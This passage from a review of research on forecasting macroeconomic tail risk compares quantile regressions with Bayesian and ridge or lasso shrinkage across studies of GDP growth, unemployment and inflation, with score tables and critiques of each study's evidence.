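| Averaging | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1.07 | 40 of 44 |
| Partial quantile regression | 0.88 | 0.52 | 1.42 | 42 of 44 |
| Minnesota, fixed | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 44 of 44 |
| Minnesota, estimated | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 43 of 44 |
| Horseshoe | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 43 of 44 |

Four methods are practically tied on average. The fixed Minnesota prior is the only one that beat the benchmark every time, so a risk-averse forecaster would have picked it in 2022. The other two Bayesian versions were nearly as safe, but their gains were about half as large. These results support the Minnesota prior with conventional settings more than Bayesian methods in general.

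By March 2024, Carriero and colleagues had reversed the ranking. In the abstract of the version they released through the Centre for Economic Policy Research, they described Bayesian quantile regression as dominating frequentist (non-Bayesian) quantile regression. They kept that conclusion in the published article. Neither abstract mentions partial quantile regression.

The published study also covers GDP growth in some other advanced economies, according to *An improved model to forecast tail risk to macro indicators* (Marcellino, 2025), a short summary of the article. The gains from Bayesian shrinkage are relatively large and consistent in applications with more than a few predictors. That fits the results from the small GDP model of 2022, where shrinkage did little to improve the tail forecasts.

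#### Are the forecasts any good in absolute terms?

Relative scores rank forecasts but don't measure whether the best one is good. The published study therefore also tests whether forecasts are optimal, meaning that information available when they were made couldn't have improved them. Marcellino reports that the tests typically reject optimality for simple frequentist forecasts and don't reject it for Bayesian ones.

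Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, explain one way to run such a test. It checks a weaker property called autocalibration, which requires only that the forecast makes the best use of the information in the forecast itself. For a given quantile, the steps are:

1. Run a quantile regression of the outcomes on a constant and the past forecasts.
2. Check whether the constant is 0 and the slope is 1. If so, the forecasts need no adjustment.
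3. Combine the results across quantiles and horizons into one statistic, and judge its size by resampling blocks of the data.

Overfitting should pull the slope below 1. Suppose that a forecast equals the true quantile plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. The slope is then 0.5, so when the forecast drops by 2 points, the true quantile has typically dropped by only 1. Shrinkage damps the forecast's swings and should move the slope toward 1, so the pattern Marcellino reports is what we would expect if noise were the main fault of unpenalised forecasts.

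Passing the test is only weak evidence of a good forecast, though. A constant forecast equal to the correct long-run quantile is perfectly autocalibrated but contains no information about the coming year. With about seven outcomes beyond a 5% quantile forecast, the test may also fail to detect a bad forecast.

Simple quantile regressions don't always fail either. Fosten and colleagues applied their test to US forecasts from financial conditions indicators and rejected autocalibration for the four series as a group, but the problem was confined to inflation-type series and did not extend to industrial production and employment growth. Calibration was also poorer at the most extreme quantile they considered.

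#### What Carriero and colleagues recommend

In 2022, Carriero and colleagues recommended partial or Bayesian quantile regression for new work on risks to growth, inflation and unemployment. At a minimum, they wanted users of ordinary quantile regression to check their results against one method with shrinkage. Marcellino now recommends Bayesian quantile regression instead of ordinary quantile regression.

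The 2022 scores support that advice well for unemployment and inflation, but less well for the 5% quantile of GDP growth a year ahead, the forecast that made growth at risk popular. For that quantile, the Minnesota prior with 29 predictors had a loss only 3% lower than the original two-predictor model's. Partial quantile regression's loss was 30% lower, a difference that was significant at the 10% level but based on about seven bad outcomes.

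## GDP growth forecasts with more than 200 predictors

When predictors outnumber observations, unpenalised quantile regression has no unique solution. Suppose the only quarter on record had growth of 2% and two indicators that both stood at 1. Coefficients of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all fit perfectly, so they have the same check loss. But if the indicators move to 1 and 3 next quarter, they forecast growth of 2%, 6% and 4% respectively. Adding even a tiny ridge penalty makes 1 and 1 the unique solution.

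Studies that put most of FRED-QD into a model of GDP growth therefore can't use the usual benchmark. They can compare shrinkage methods with each other, but this doesn't show whether the extra predictors improve the forecasts. They can also compare a large model with a small one, though any difference in accuracy then combines the effect of shrinkage with the effect of the added information.

### The horseshoe in simulations

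Kohns and Szendrei compared shrinkage methods with each other. Their rivals to the horseshoe were three Bayesian priors from the lasso family: the lasso itself, the elastic net, and the adaptive lasso, which gives each coefficient its own penalty. They began with simulated data, where the true coefficients are known, and used three patterns:

- sparse, with 5 useful predictors among 405
- dense, with 200 predictors that all have a coefficient of 0.85
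- mixed, with 400 predictors like those in the dense pattern and 200 useless ones

The simulations combine each pattern with four kinds of error term: normal, fat-tailed, and two in which one predictor also changes the spread of outcomes. The table gives the typical estimation error per coefficient with normal error terms, at τ = 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 in that order.

| Pattern | Observations | Horseshoe | Lasso | Elastic net | Adaptive lasso |
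|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 100 | 0.045, 0.034, 0.050 | 0.051, 0.050, 0.146 | 0.046, 0.053, 0.113 | 0.075, 0.043, 0.080 |
| Dense | 100 | 0.711, 0.709, 0.722 | 0.780, 0.728, 0.816 | 0.739, 0.679, 0.781 | 1.271, 1.250, 1.265 |
| Mixed | 100 | 0.747, 0.754, 0.766 | 0.821, 0.716, 0.870 | 0.776, 0.696, 0.835 | 0.682, 0.671, 0.687 |
| Dense | 400 | 0.136, 0.112, 0.133 | 0.118, 0.100, 0.118 | 0.106, 0.096, 0.110 | 0.111, 0.096, 0.110 |
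| Mixed | 400 | 0.487, 0.486, 0.490 | 0.560, 0.544, 0.554 | 0.513, 0.507, 0.514 | 0.837, 0.830, 0.846 |

Kohns and Szendrei call this measure coefficient bias, but it is a root mean squared error, so it also includes noise. They report that forecast errors followed the same pattern.

The horseshoe did best in the sparse pattern, as its design would suggest, and its errors grew less than the lasso's from the median to the tails. In the dense pattern with 400 observations, it did worst at every quantile. With 100 observations, all the methods learned little in the dense and mixed patterns. Setting every coefficient to zero would give an error of about 0.85 in the dense pattern and 0.69 in the mixed one, where the horseshoe did slightly worse than that.

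In the sparse row, the lasso's error is almost three times as large at the 90% quantile as at the 10% quantile, even though normal errors are symmetric and the two quantiles should be equally hard to estimate. The constant probably explains this. Its true value is −0.28 at the 10% quantile and 2.28 at the 90% quantile, and the priors seem to shrink it toward zero along with the slopes. Shrinking the constant all the way to zero would alone produce an error of about 0.11 at the 90% quantile. Forecasters normally exempt the constant from shrinkage, so part of the horseshoe's advantage in the upper tail may not carry over to practice. Kohns and Szendrei note that the horseshoe shrinks the constant too much in the dense and mixed patterns.

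The sampler may also have worsened the results for the lasso and elastic net. A standard check compares the variation between several chains of draws with the variation within them. The ratio should be close to 1, and values above 1.1 suggest that the chains haven't converged. For the lasso and elastic net, it was about 1.2 in the sparse pattern and above 1.6 in the dense one, compared with less than 1.01 for the horseshoe.

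In the sparse pattern, the horseshoe was less consistently the most accurate method when a predictor changed the spread of outcomes. In one of these two cases, the elastic net had smaller errors than the horseshoe at the 10% quantile (0.053 against 0.061) and at the median, but larger errors at the 90% quantile. All the methods did poorly at separating a predictor's effect on the spread from the shift in the constant. In the mixed pattern, the horseshoe recovered the differences in a predictor's effect across quantiles only with 1,000 observations, or 250 years of quarterly data.

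### The horseshoe in GDP forecasts

Kohns and Szendrei forecast quarterly US GDP growth one to four quarters ahead, using 229 FRED-QD predictors with data from 1970 onward. Their first forecasts used only 50 quarters of data, so there were more than four predictors for every observation.

They measured accuracy at each quantile with a pseudo-R². This takes a method's forecasts, runs a quantile regression of the outcomes on a constant and those forecasts, and calculates

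$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\text{check loss with the constant and the forecast}}{\text{check loss with the constant alone}}.$$

The next table compares the horseshoe with whichever of the three rivals did best in each case. Higher values are better.

| Quarters ahead | Horseshoe, τ = 0.05 | Best rival | Horseshoe, τ = 0.50 | Best rival | Horseshoe, τ = 0.95 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
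| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The horseshoe's advantage is largest at the 5% quantile. In the table, only the adaptive lasso outperformed it, and only at the 95% quantile four quarters ahead. The horseshoe also had a lower average log score than the lasso and the elastic net two quarters ahead. The log score measures the quality of a whole forecast distribution by the density it assigned to the actual outcome.

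The regression corrects any constant error or wrong scale in the forecasts before measuring the loss, so these figures aren't quantile scores and make bad forecasts look better than they are. For example, a 5% quantile forecast that is always ten points too low gets the same pseudo-R² as one at the right level. The regression also estimates the correction from the same outcomes used to measure the loss. With fewer than 150 forecasts, only about seven outcomes lie below the corrected 5% line, which may be why the fit looks better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead.

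The horseshoe forecasts were better calibrated than those of the three rivals, but probably not well calibrated. Kohns and Szendrei tested whether outcomes fell below each forecast quantile as often as they should, and found significant failures for all three rivals but not for the horseshoe. However, the horseshoe's largest gap between intended and actual frequencies was 19 to 25 percentage points, depending on the horizon. By the usual formula for about 148 independent forecasts, any gap above roughly 13 points is significant at the 1% level.

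All the methods used the same data, so the comparison isolates the form and strength of shrinkage. It includes no small model, so it can't show whether 229 predictors forecast better than two. The only external benchmark is the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The horseshoe's median forecasts had a root mean squared error of 0.006 one quarter ahead and 0.004 at longer horizons, compared with 0.005 and 0.004 for the survey. The horseshoe did about as well as the professional forecasters, which is respectable but also suggests that the lasso-type models, with errors of 0.007 to 0.015, were weak competitors.

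### A large model against a small one

In *Nonlinearities in macroeconomic tail risk through the lens of big data*, Prüser and Huber included a small model, the growth-at-risk regression of Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, but their main benchmark was a large model with the Minnesota prior at its conventional fixed settings. They started with FRED-QD data from 1971Q1 to 1991Q1, forecast one and four quarters ahead, and added one quarter at a time until 2021Q3.

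The following table instead divides each large model's score by the small model's, using rounded scores. The scores are continuous ranked probability scores weighted toward one tail, and lower is better. Like the horseshoe, the normal-gamma and Dirichlet–Laplace priors give each coefficient its own scale.

| Prior in the large linear model | Left tail, 1 quarter | Right tail, 1 quarter | Left tail, 4 quarters | Right tail, 4 quarters |
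|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Minnesota, estimated | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Lasso | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Minnesota, fixed | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Normal-gamma | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Horseshoe | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Dirichlet–Laplace | 0.99 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

With a ridge prior, the large model's left-tail loss was about 15% lower than the small model's, both one quarter and one year ahead. Prüser and Huber found most of the differences between the ridge and small models statistically significant. With a horseshoe prior, the large model's loss was 5% lower one quarter ahead and no lower one year ahead. The large dataset therefore contains useful information about tail risk, but a forecaster who chooses the wrong prior could easily miss it.

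These comparisons with the small model reflect both shrinkage and added information. Comparing ridge with the fixed Minnesota prior comes much closer to isolating the amount of shrinkage, because the predictors are the same and both priors favour many small coefficients. Ridge had a lower quantile score at every quantile plotted, by up to 15% to 20% in the tails and by less at the median. This result is expected under the noise argument when one model shrinks too little, and it is some of the best support for that argument in GDP data.

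These results come from full sampling of the posterior. The horseshoe did worse under the faster variational approximation, which raised its left-tail score one quarter ahead from 1.02 to 1.12 times that of the fixed Minnesota benchmark.

Models with a ridge prior can forecast well, but their forecasts are somewhat harder to interpret. Prüser and Huber tried to summarise each model's forecasts with a short list of predictors. They found that almost no predictors stood out for the lower tail of the linear models, except real money growth under the normal-gamma prior. A central bank using the ridge model could report that risk had risen but might struggle to name a cause.

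### Why the rankings differ

Kohns and Szendrei found that the horseshoe prior did clearly better than the alternatives they tested, while Prüser and Huber found that it did about as well as a fixed Minnesota prior or slightly worse. These results don't conflict, because Kohns and Szendrei never tried a Minnesota or ridge prior. The number of predictors doesn't explain the difference, since both studies drew on the same very large database, and the horseshoe and Minnesota priors also did about equally well at the 5% quantile in the 29-predictor GDP model of Carriero and colleagues.

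The number of predictors does explain a different reversal, in whether fixed or estimated Minnesota settings forecast better. The fixed settings did better almost every time in the unemployment and inflation models of Carriero and colleagues, which had at most five predictors, but the estimated ones did better at both horizons in Prüser and Huber's large models. Prüser and Huber concluded that the fixed settings shrink too little at this size. To give 200 uncorrelated predictors the same combined variance as 28, a forecaster would have to cut the variance for each one from 0.01 to 0.0014. Estimating the tightness allows the forecaster to base a cut of this kind on the data.

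The lasso did much worse than the horseshoe in one study and better in the other. In their earlier working paper, Kohns and Szendrei attribute the lasso's weakness to its prior, which lets strong signals through but doesn't shrink noise enough when there are many useless predictors. In their GDP forecasts, the lasso-type priors produced wildly extreme quantiles in the early years, when data were scarcest. In Prüser and Huber's version, however, the lasso shrank more than any other prior and left almost every coefficient very small. The amount of shrinkage differed because the studies made different assumptions about the penalty's likely size.

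Heavy average shrinkage isn't enough for good forecasts. Prüser and Huber's worst-performing prior, the Dirichlet–Laplace, also shrank coefficients heavily overall. They suspect that it set most coefficients close to zero but left too many large, which caused overfitting. The horseshoe carries a similar risk. In Kohns and Szendrei's GDP model, it gave an effective model size of only 8 to 15 predictors out of 229.

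The sample period may matter too. Kohns and Szendrei's data seem to end in 2019, judging by the number of quarters, while Prüser and Huber's include the pandemic. A model that relies on a few predictors with large coefficients can produce wild forecasts when one of them moves far outside its past range. Scoring a horseshoe and a ridge model with and without 2020 would show how much this matters, but neither study reports that comparison.

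### Nonlinear terms and the pandemic

A linear model assumes that when a credit spread rises by twice as much, predicted growth falls by twice as much. Prüser and Huber relaxed this assumption by adding squares and cubes of the predictors, splines that let each predictor's slope change over its range, or a Gaussian process that makes similar forecasts for quarters with similar data. Here they compared each model with the linear model under a ridge prior. All the models used the same underlying data, so these scores measure the value of the nonlinear terms under a given prior.

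| Nonlinear terms, ridge prior | Period | Left tail, 1 quarter | Right tail, 1 quarter | Left tail, 4 quarters | Right tail, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares and cubes | 1991–2021 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Squares and cubes | 2006–2021 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Splines | 1991–2021 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
| Splines | 2006–2021 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian process | 1991–2021 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
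| Gaussian process | 2006–2021 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Over the full period, the gains were mostly in the right tail, where the Gaussian process reduced the loss by as much as 25% at individual quantiles. Its best gain in the left tail was about 5%. None of the full-period differences between nonlinear and linear models was significant. Prüser and Huber concluded that a large linear model is enough for growth at risk.

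The results from 2006 onward look better, and some of the Gaussian process gains in the tails were significant. But plots of the scores over time show that the gains came mainly from the financial crisis and the pandemic. The splines did poorly until 2020 and then improved sharply.

One quarter can have a large effect on measured accuracy in the right tail. GDP grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020. Suppose that a model always forecasts a 95% quantile of 6%, and that growth is 2.5% in 121 quarters and 33% in one. The 121 ordinary quarters add 21 to the total check loss, and the exceptional one adds 26. A model that forecast 16% instead of 6% for that quarter would cut the total loss by a fifth, even if it was no better in any other quarter. Squares and cubes of the predictors make such a jump in the forecast likely, because they magnify the extreme values that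 many predictors took in the spring of 2020. The right-tail gains may therefore reflect the rebound from lockdown more than ordinary booms.

### A ridge benchmark with 123 predictors

*Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) used a smaller panel of 123 FRED-MD series, but its forecasts run through the first quarter of 2026. It forecast average growth over the next four quarters with a ridge quantile regression in the style of Chi and colleagues. The penalty applies only to the 123 series, not to current growth or any indicator being tested, such as the NFCI.

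Ortiz and Rodrigo chose one penalty for each region of the distribution, using forecasts for periods up to 2007. For the 5% to 25% quantiles, λ was 0.56. For the centre and the upper tail it was 100, which leaves the panel almost no influence on the forecast. Noise alone would call for more shrinkage in the lower tail than in the centre, so the panel presumably contained more information about bad years than about normal ones. Chi and colleagues found the same for sharp rises in unemployment. The panel may still be useful in the centre and upper tail, because Ortiz and Rodrigo took the strongest penalty whose score was statistically indistinguishable from the best. With the best-scoring penalties, the panel affected the forecasts in every region.

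Even in the lower tail, the panel did not capture all the useful information in the NFCI. Adding the index reduced the loss by 16% in that tail but increased it by 4% in the centre and 3% in the upper tail. The penalty was the same with and without the index, so these changes reflect the information it added and the noise from estimating one more unpenalised coefficient. The lower-tail result suggests that a strong predictor should be exempt from a penalty designed for many weak ones.

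Ortiz and Rodrigo also added a deliberately useless predictor, the length of the minutes of Federal Reserve policy meetings. It raised the loss by 3.7% in the lower tail and by 0.3% in the centre. This fits the claim that noise increases the loss more in the tails, but the increase in the upper tail was only 0.4%, and the test used only one useless predictor.

### Adding text

Ortiz and Rodrigo mainly wanted to test whether those minutes help forecast growth. Their most successful measure was an index of hidden dissent developed by Tsang and Yang. A language model learns how the minutes read when members formally dissent, then scores the disagreement in every meeting, including those with unanimous votes. The table shows how much adding this index reduced the quantile loss.

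| Benchmark | All quantiles | Lower (5%–25%) | Centre (30%–70%) | Upper (75%–95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 series | 4.1% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| 123 series and the NFCI | 5.9% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 1.1% |

The gains were mainly in the centre of the distribution. With the NFCI included, forecasts also improved in the lower region, around the 20% and 25% quantiles. At the 5% quantile, the loss rose by 1.3%. Dropping the pandemic quarters hardly changed the overall gains.

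Ortiz and Rodrigo fixed the penalties and the two main tests before they produced any forecasts, which makes a lucky result less likely. But they estimate that their 70 overlapping forecasts contain only about as much information as 20 independent ones. The lower-tail gain also disappeared when they applied the ridge penalty to the index as well as the other series, so a forecaster who simply added the index to a large dataset would have missed the gain.

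A second text study reports a much larger improvement at the 5% quantile, but on weaker evidence. In *Words Matter*, Isler (2025) measured the tone of about 767,000 annual and quarterly company reports by counting positive and negative words, then used the resulting weekly index in a small quantile regression to forecast GDP growth one quarter ahead. The quantile score was 0.889, 31% lower than the 1.296 from a similar regression on the weekly NFCI (p = 0.077). In recessions the reduction was 12% and not significant.

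The spring of 2020 probably dominates these scores. The reports start in 1994 and each regression uses 80 quarters, which leaves about 40 forecasts, beginning around 2015. Isler lists the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 among those tested, which seems inconsistent with these dates. If the 5% quantile forecast for the second quarter of 2020 was −3% and growth was −30%, that quarter alone added about 0.64 to the average loss. Isler also reports that the 80-quarter window and the chosen number of weekly lags gave the best results of those tried, so the 31% partly reflects hindsight.

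Isler compares two small models that treat their weekly data in the same way, so the comparison is about which information to use. Because neither model has many predictors, it remains unknown whether the tone of company reports would improve a ridge regression on FRED-QD.

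## Unemployment, inflation and other series with large predictor sets

FRED-MD covers more than 700 months and has only about 130 series, so an unpenalised quantile regression can include every series and still have a unique solution. This is not possible with FRED-QD. The unpenalised regression usually forecasts badly, but comparing it with a penalised one shows how much of a large model's accuracy comes from shrinkage.

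### Unemployment, from full shrinkage to none

Chi and colleagues made this comparison for the monthly change in the US unemployment rate, forecasting one month ahead with 130 predictors. They also tried neural networks, but the results here are for their linear quantile regression with a ridge penalty.

The penalty λ is hard to interpret, because the same value can mean heavy shrinkage at one quantile and light shrinkage at another. Chi and colleagues therefore describe each model with a complexity index,

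$$r(\lambda)=\frac{\text{variance of the fitted quantiles with penalty }\lambda}{\text{variance of the fitted quantiles with no penalty}},$$

calculated on the data up to January 1980. If a penalty halved every slope, the fitted quantile would move half as much from month to month, its variance would fall to a quarter, and the index would be 0.25.

They scored index values from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, on forecasts for the validation period, 1980 to 1999, and used the best value at each quantile for the test period, from 2000 onward.

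The next table gives the test results. The second column shows the loss of the historical quantile, and the third and fourth show how far the regression's loss was above or below it, with standard errors in brackets. The chosen index was 0.1 at the 5% quantile, 0.3 at the 90% quantile and 0.2 at the others.

| τ | Historical quantile | No shrinkage | Chosen shrinkage | Gap as a share of column 2 | Relative score |
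|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80.7 | +59.1 (16.7) | −6.0 (4.4) | 81% | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 54.4 | +15.3 (3.3) | −1.0 (2.5) | 30% | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 54.0 | +7.1 (4.2) | −3.8 (2.5) | 20% | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 79.6 | +5.7 (10.0) | −17.1 (11.0) | 29% | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 95.6 | +27.1 (13.6) | −27.0 (12.2) | 57% | 0.56 |

The relative score uses the unpenalised regression as its benchmark. Shrinkage still cut the loss by more than twice as much at the two extreme quantiles as at the median when the penalty was chosen in advance rather than in hindsight. This is the clearest evidence so far that shrinkage helps more in the tails, because the predictors, dates and model are the same at every quantile.

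The standard errors are for each model's difference from the historical quantile, not for the gap between the two models. The gap's standard error can't exceed the sum of the two. Even if it equals that sum, the gap is 3.1 standard errors at the 5% quantile, 2.1 at the 95% quantile and 1.6 at the median.

#### Avoiding harm and finding signal

Penalisation produces similar gains at both ends of the distribution, but the sources of those gains are very different. At the 95% quantile, which describes months when unemployment rises sharply, the unpenalised regression was 27 points worse than the historical quantile and the penalised regression was 27 points better. Half of the gain came from eliminating the unpenalised regression's shortfall against the historical quantile, and half came from information in the predictors that noise had obscured in the unpenalised regression.

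At the 5% quantile, which describes unusually large falls in unemployment, about nine tenths of the gain from shrinkage came from avoiding the harm done by estimating without it. The remaining improvement of 6 points is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. At the 10% quantile, no amount of shrinkage beat the historical quantile by more than 0.4 points in the test period. A forecaster interested only in months when unemployment fell sharply could have ignored all 130 predictors with very little loss of accuracy.

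The amount of shrinkage also needs less careful tuning where the signal is strong. At the 95% quantile, every index value from 0.1 to 0.7 beat the historical quantile in the test period. At the 5% quantile, only values from 0.1 to 0.3 did, and the advantage at 0.3 was very small.

Choosing the index on earlier data barely hurt the forecasts. At the 5% quantile and the median, the value chosen on 1980–1999 data was also the best from 2000 onward. At the 95% quantile, an index of 0.3 would have been better by about one point.

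#### How well noise explains the gains

Chi and colleagues divide every loss by τ(1 − τ), which makes the tail figures look large. Without that scaling, shrinkage lowered the loss by about 3.1 at the 5% quantile, 2.7 at the median and 2.6 at the 95% quantile. These absolute gains are nearly equal, which is consistent with the theory of tail noise.

The theory predicts magnitudes less accurately. With 131 coefficients, an average sample of about 620 months and normal errors, noise should raise the loss by about 17% at the median and 47% in the tails. In the test period, the unpenalised loss exceeded the penalised loss by 22% at the median, 87% at the 5% quantile and 79% at the 95% quantile. Part of the difference could be due to fat-tailed errors or to the large-sample approximation, which is poor with this many coefficients.

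#### Limits of the comparison

The historical quantile is an easy benchmark to beat. Unemployment tends to keep rising for several months once it starts, so a regression on a few recent changes might capture much of the 27-point gain at the 95% quantile. The tables don't include such a regression, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on the 130 predictors. This doesn't affect the comparison between penalised and unpenalised models.

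Chi and colleagues also use revised data and ignore differences in when agencies publish each series. Their test period includes the pandemic, and they do not report losses that exclude it. They also report no squared-error losses, so results for the median have to substitute for results for the mean.

They report that the same conclusions hold for other variables and horizons, but they show only charts as evidence. In the charts, the predictors helped to anticipate rises in unemployment a year ahead and falls in industrial production a month ahead, in each case the bad tail of the distribution.

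### Lasso and factors for four monthly series

In *Forecasting the distribution of economic variables in a data-rich environment*, Manzan (2015) asked whether using a large dataset improves on a good forecast based only on a variable's own past. The dataset had 143 monthly US series, but models with an expanding estimation window used only the 118 that start in 1960.

Manzan forecast growth in industrial production, payroll employment, consumer prices and the core PCE price index at eleven quantiles, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The forecasts cover 438 months, from January 1975 to June 2011.

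The benchmark is an autoregression with stochastic volatility, which is much harder to beat than a historical quantile. It predicts a variable from its own lags and lets the variance of the errors drift over time, so the forecast distribution can widen in turbulent periods and narrow in calm ones.

Manzan compared it with a quantile regression on lags alone and with several methods that added information from the large dataset. One added three or five principal components. Another added all the series and applied a lasso penalty to their coefficients but not to those of the lags. Others refitted the model without a penalty, using the variables the lasso had selected, or built three factors from the ten variables with the largest lasso coefficients.

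#### A penalty set by simulated luck

Manzan didn't choose the lasso penalty from past forecast scores. The method, which Belloni and Chernozhukov proposed in 2011, works out how useful a useless predictor could appear by chance. If a quantile is correct, each outcome falls below it with probability τ regardless of the predictors, and a computer can simulate such outcomes with random numbers:

1. For every month t, draw a random number $U_t$ between 0 and 1.
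2. For each predictor j, calculate $\left|\sum_t(\tau-1\{U_t<\tau\})\,x_{j,t}\right|$. This measures how quickly the check loss would appear to fall as the predictor's coefficient moves away from zero.
3. Record the largest value among all the predictors.
4. Repeat many times, find the level that this maximum exceeds in only 5% of the simulations, and double it to get λ.

With a penalty above the simulated level, the lasso rarely keeps a predictor that is pure noise. The method uses the actual predictors, so it also accounts for their correlations. It has an advantage in the tails because it doesn't choose the penalty based on a handful of past recessions. Doubling the level makes the rule cautious, so it may also exclude some predictors with a weak signal.

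#### Results against the benchmark

Manzan reports Diebold–Mariano-type test statistics. Negative values favour the quantile regression, and values below −1.645 are significant at the 5% level. The table compares the regression on lags alone with the lasso, both estimated on an expanding window.

| Variable | Months ahead | Lags, τ = 0.10 | Lags, 0.50 | Lags, 0.90 | Lasso, τ = 0.10 | Lasso, 0.50 | Lasso, 0.90 |
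|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 3 | −0.71 | −0.46 | 1.65 | −1.61 | −1.82 | 0.15 |
| Industrial production | 6 | −1.85 | −0.93 | 0.63 | −2.95 | −1.70 | −1.46 |
| Industrial production | 12 | −2.55 | −2.52 | −1.90 | −3.27 | −1.87 | −2.73 |
| Employment | 3 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 4.38 | −0.61 | −0.43 | 2.19 |
| Employment | 6 | −1.44 | −2.01 | 2.18 | −2.63 | −1.72 | −0.15 |
| Employment | 12 | −2.39 | −3.32 | −1.40 | −3.12 | −2.43 | −2.24 |
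| Consumer prices | 3 | 0.32 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −0.23 | −1.24 | 0.45 |
| Consumer prices | 6 | −2.56 | −0.93 | 1.41 | −3.19 | −0.99 | 1.24 |
| Consumer prices | 12 | −1.39 | −0.74 | 0.52 | −1.78 | −0.83 | 0.24 |
| Core prices | 3 | −2.63 | −3.00 | 1.17 | −2.24 | −2.88 | 0.44 |
| Core prices | 6 | 0.20 | 1.81 | 4.29 | 0.22 | 1.26 | 1.75 |
| Core prices | 12 | −0.60 | 0.72 | 1.24 | −0.59 | −0.26 | −0.18 |

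The lasso did best for industrial production and employment a year ahead, where it beat the benchmark significantly at all three quantiles. But the regression on lags alone also beat it significantly in five of those six cases, so much of the lasso's success there may have come from using quantile regression rather than from the 118 series.

Comparing the two regressions with each other gives a better idea of what the series added. For industrial production and employment, the lasso has the more favourable statistic in all six cases at each of the 10% and 90% quantiles, but in only three of six at the median. This fits Manzan's conclusion that macroeconomic indicators help mainly in the tails. The evidence is indirect, though, because a stronger test statistic needn't mean a larger gain, and Manzan didn't test the two regressions against each other.

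The dataset helped less with inflation. Six months ahead, the lasso beat the benchmark in the lower tail of consumer price inflation, but so did the regression on lags. In the upper tail, which matters most to a central bank worried about inflation, neither regression beat the benchmark at any horizon. The lasso did even worse for core inflation six months ahead, where its statistic of 1.75 at the 90% quantile favours the benchmark.

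Principal components gave broadly similar results to the lasso. Shorter samples tended to weaken the lower-tail results. When Manzan replaced the expanding window with a fixed window of about 15 years, the lasso's statistic for the 10% quantile of employment six months ahead went from −2.63 to −1.14. The statistic for the regression on lags also moved closer to zero, from −1.44 to −0.53, so the number of predictors can't fully explain the weaker results.

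None of these comparisons includes an unpenalised regression on all 118 series, so they show whether a large dataset is worth using with regularisation, but not how much shrinkage improves the forecasts.

#### The 2008–09 recession

Manzan also examined the forecasts the models would have made around the Federal Reserve's policy meetings in January 2007, 2008 and 2009. In January 2008, a month after the recession began, the regression on lags still had a positive median forecast for industrial production. The lasso's median forecast was close to zero, and its estimated probability of a decline was above one half. This was a useful warning, although production then fell much further than any of the models predicted.

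A year later, the wider dataset again helped the lasso. The lasso's median forecast for industrial production turned positive in June 2009, the month the recession ended, while the median from the regression on lags didn't turn positive until January 2010.

In its inflation forecasts from the same month, the lasso and the factor model, both estimated on the expanding window, put even the highest quantile of consumer price inflation below zero, but consumer prices rose by almost 3% over 2009. The indicators were far outside their usual range, and a penalty on the coefficients doesn't prevent extreme predictor values from producing extreme forecasts. The lasso estimated on the shorter window stayed close to the forecast from lags alone and avoided this mistake.

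### The same question with newer methods

Kynigakis and Panopoulou (2025), in *Modeling the distribution of key economic indicators in a data-rich environment*, revisit Manzan's question with 126 FRED-MD predictors and many more methods. They forecast industrial production, consumer prices and payroll employment one month ahead. Their 361 forecasts run from December 1989 to December 2019, and they estimate each model on the previous 240 months.

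They start with a quantile regression on up to 12 lags of the target and then use the predictors to explain the residuals. They try 23 ways of doing this, including several nonlinear methods. The table shows the linear methods closest to those already discussed. As before, negative numbers mean the method did better than the benchmark. The benchmark again has stochastic volatility, but only one lag.

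| Method | Industrial production, τ = 0.10 | 0.50 | Consumer prices, τ = 0.10 | 0.50 | Employment, τ = 0.10 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own lags only | −2.62 | −2.52 | −1.29 | −3.05 | −3.44 | −3.64 |
| Principal components | −2.97 | −3.16 | −1.46 | −3.05 | −3.81 | −4.06 |
| Lasso on all 126 predictors | 0.60 | −0.22 | −1.95 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.24 |
| Lasso's top ten, refitted | −2.32 | −2.20 | −1.34 | −3.59 | −1.87 | −2.64 |
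| Average of one-predictor forecasts | −2.19 | −2.04 | −1.42 | −1.25 | −2.66 | −1.70 |
| One-predictor forecasts, lasso weights | −2.56 | −2.83 | −1.91 | −3.02 | −2.82 | −3.27 |

Own lags account for most of the advantage over the benchmark here too. Principal components score slightly better than lags alone for industrial production and employment. Simple averaging scores worse except in the lower tail of inflation, although it performed respectably in the smaller models of Carriero and colleagues. An equal-weighted average of 126 forecasts probably includes many that are useless for any one target.

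At the 90% quantile, none of the 23 methods significantly beat the benchmark for any of the three variables. Kynigakis and Panopoulou conclude that a large dataset mainly improves the lower and middle parts of the distribution. For production and employment, recessions appear in the lower part, so this agrees with what Chi and colleagues found for rises in unemployment.

#### Why the lasso did badly

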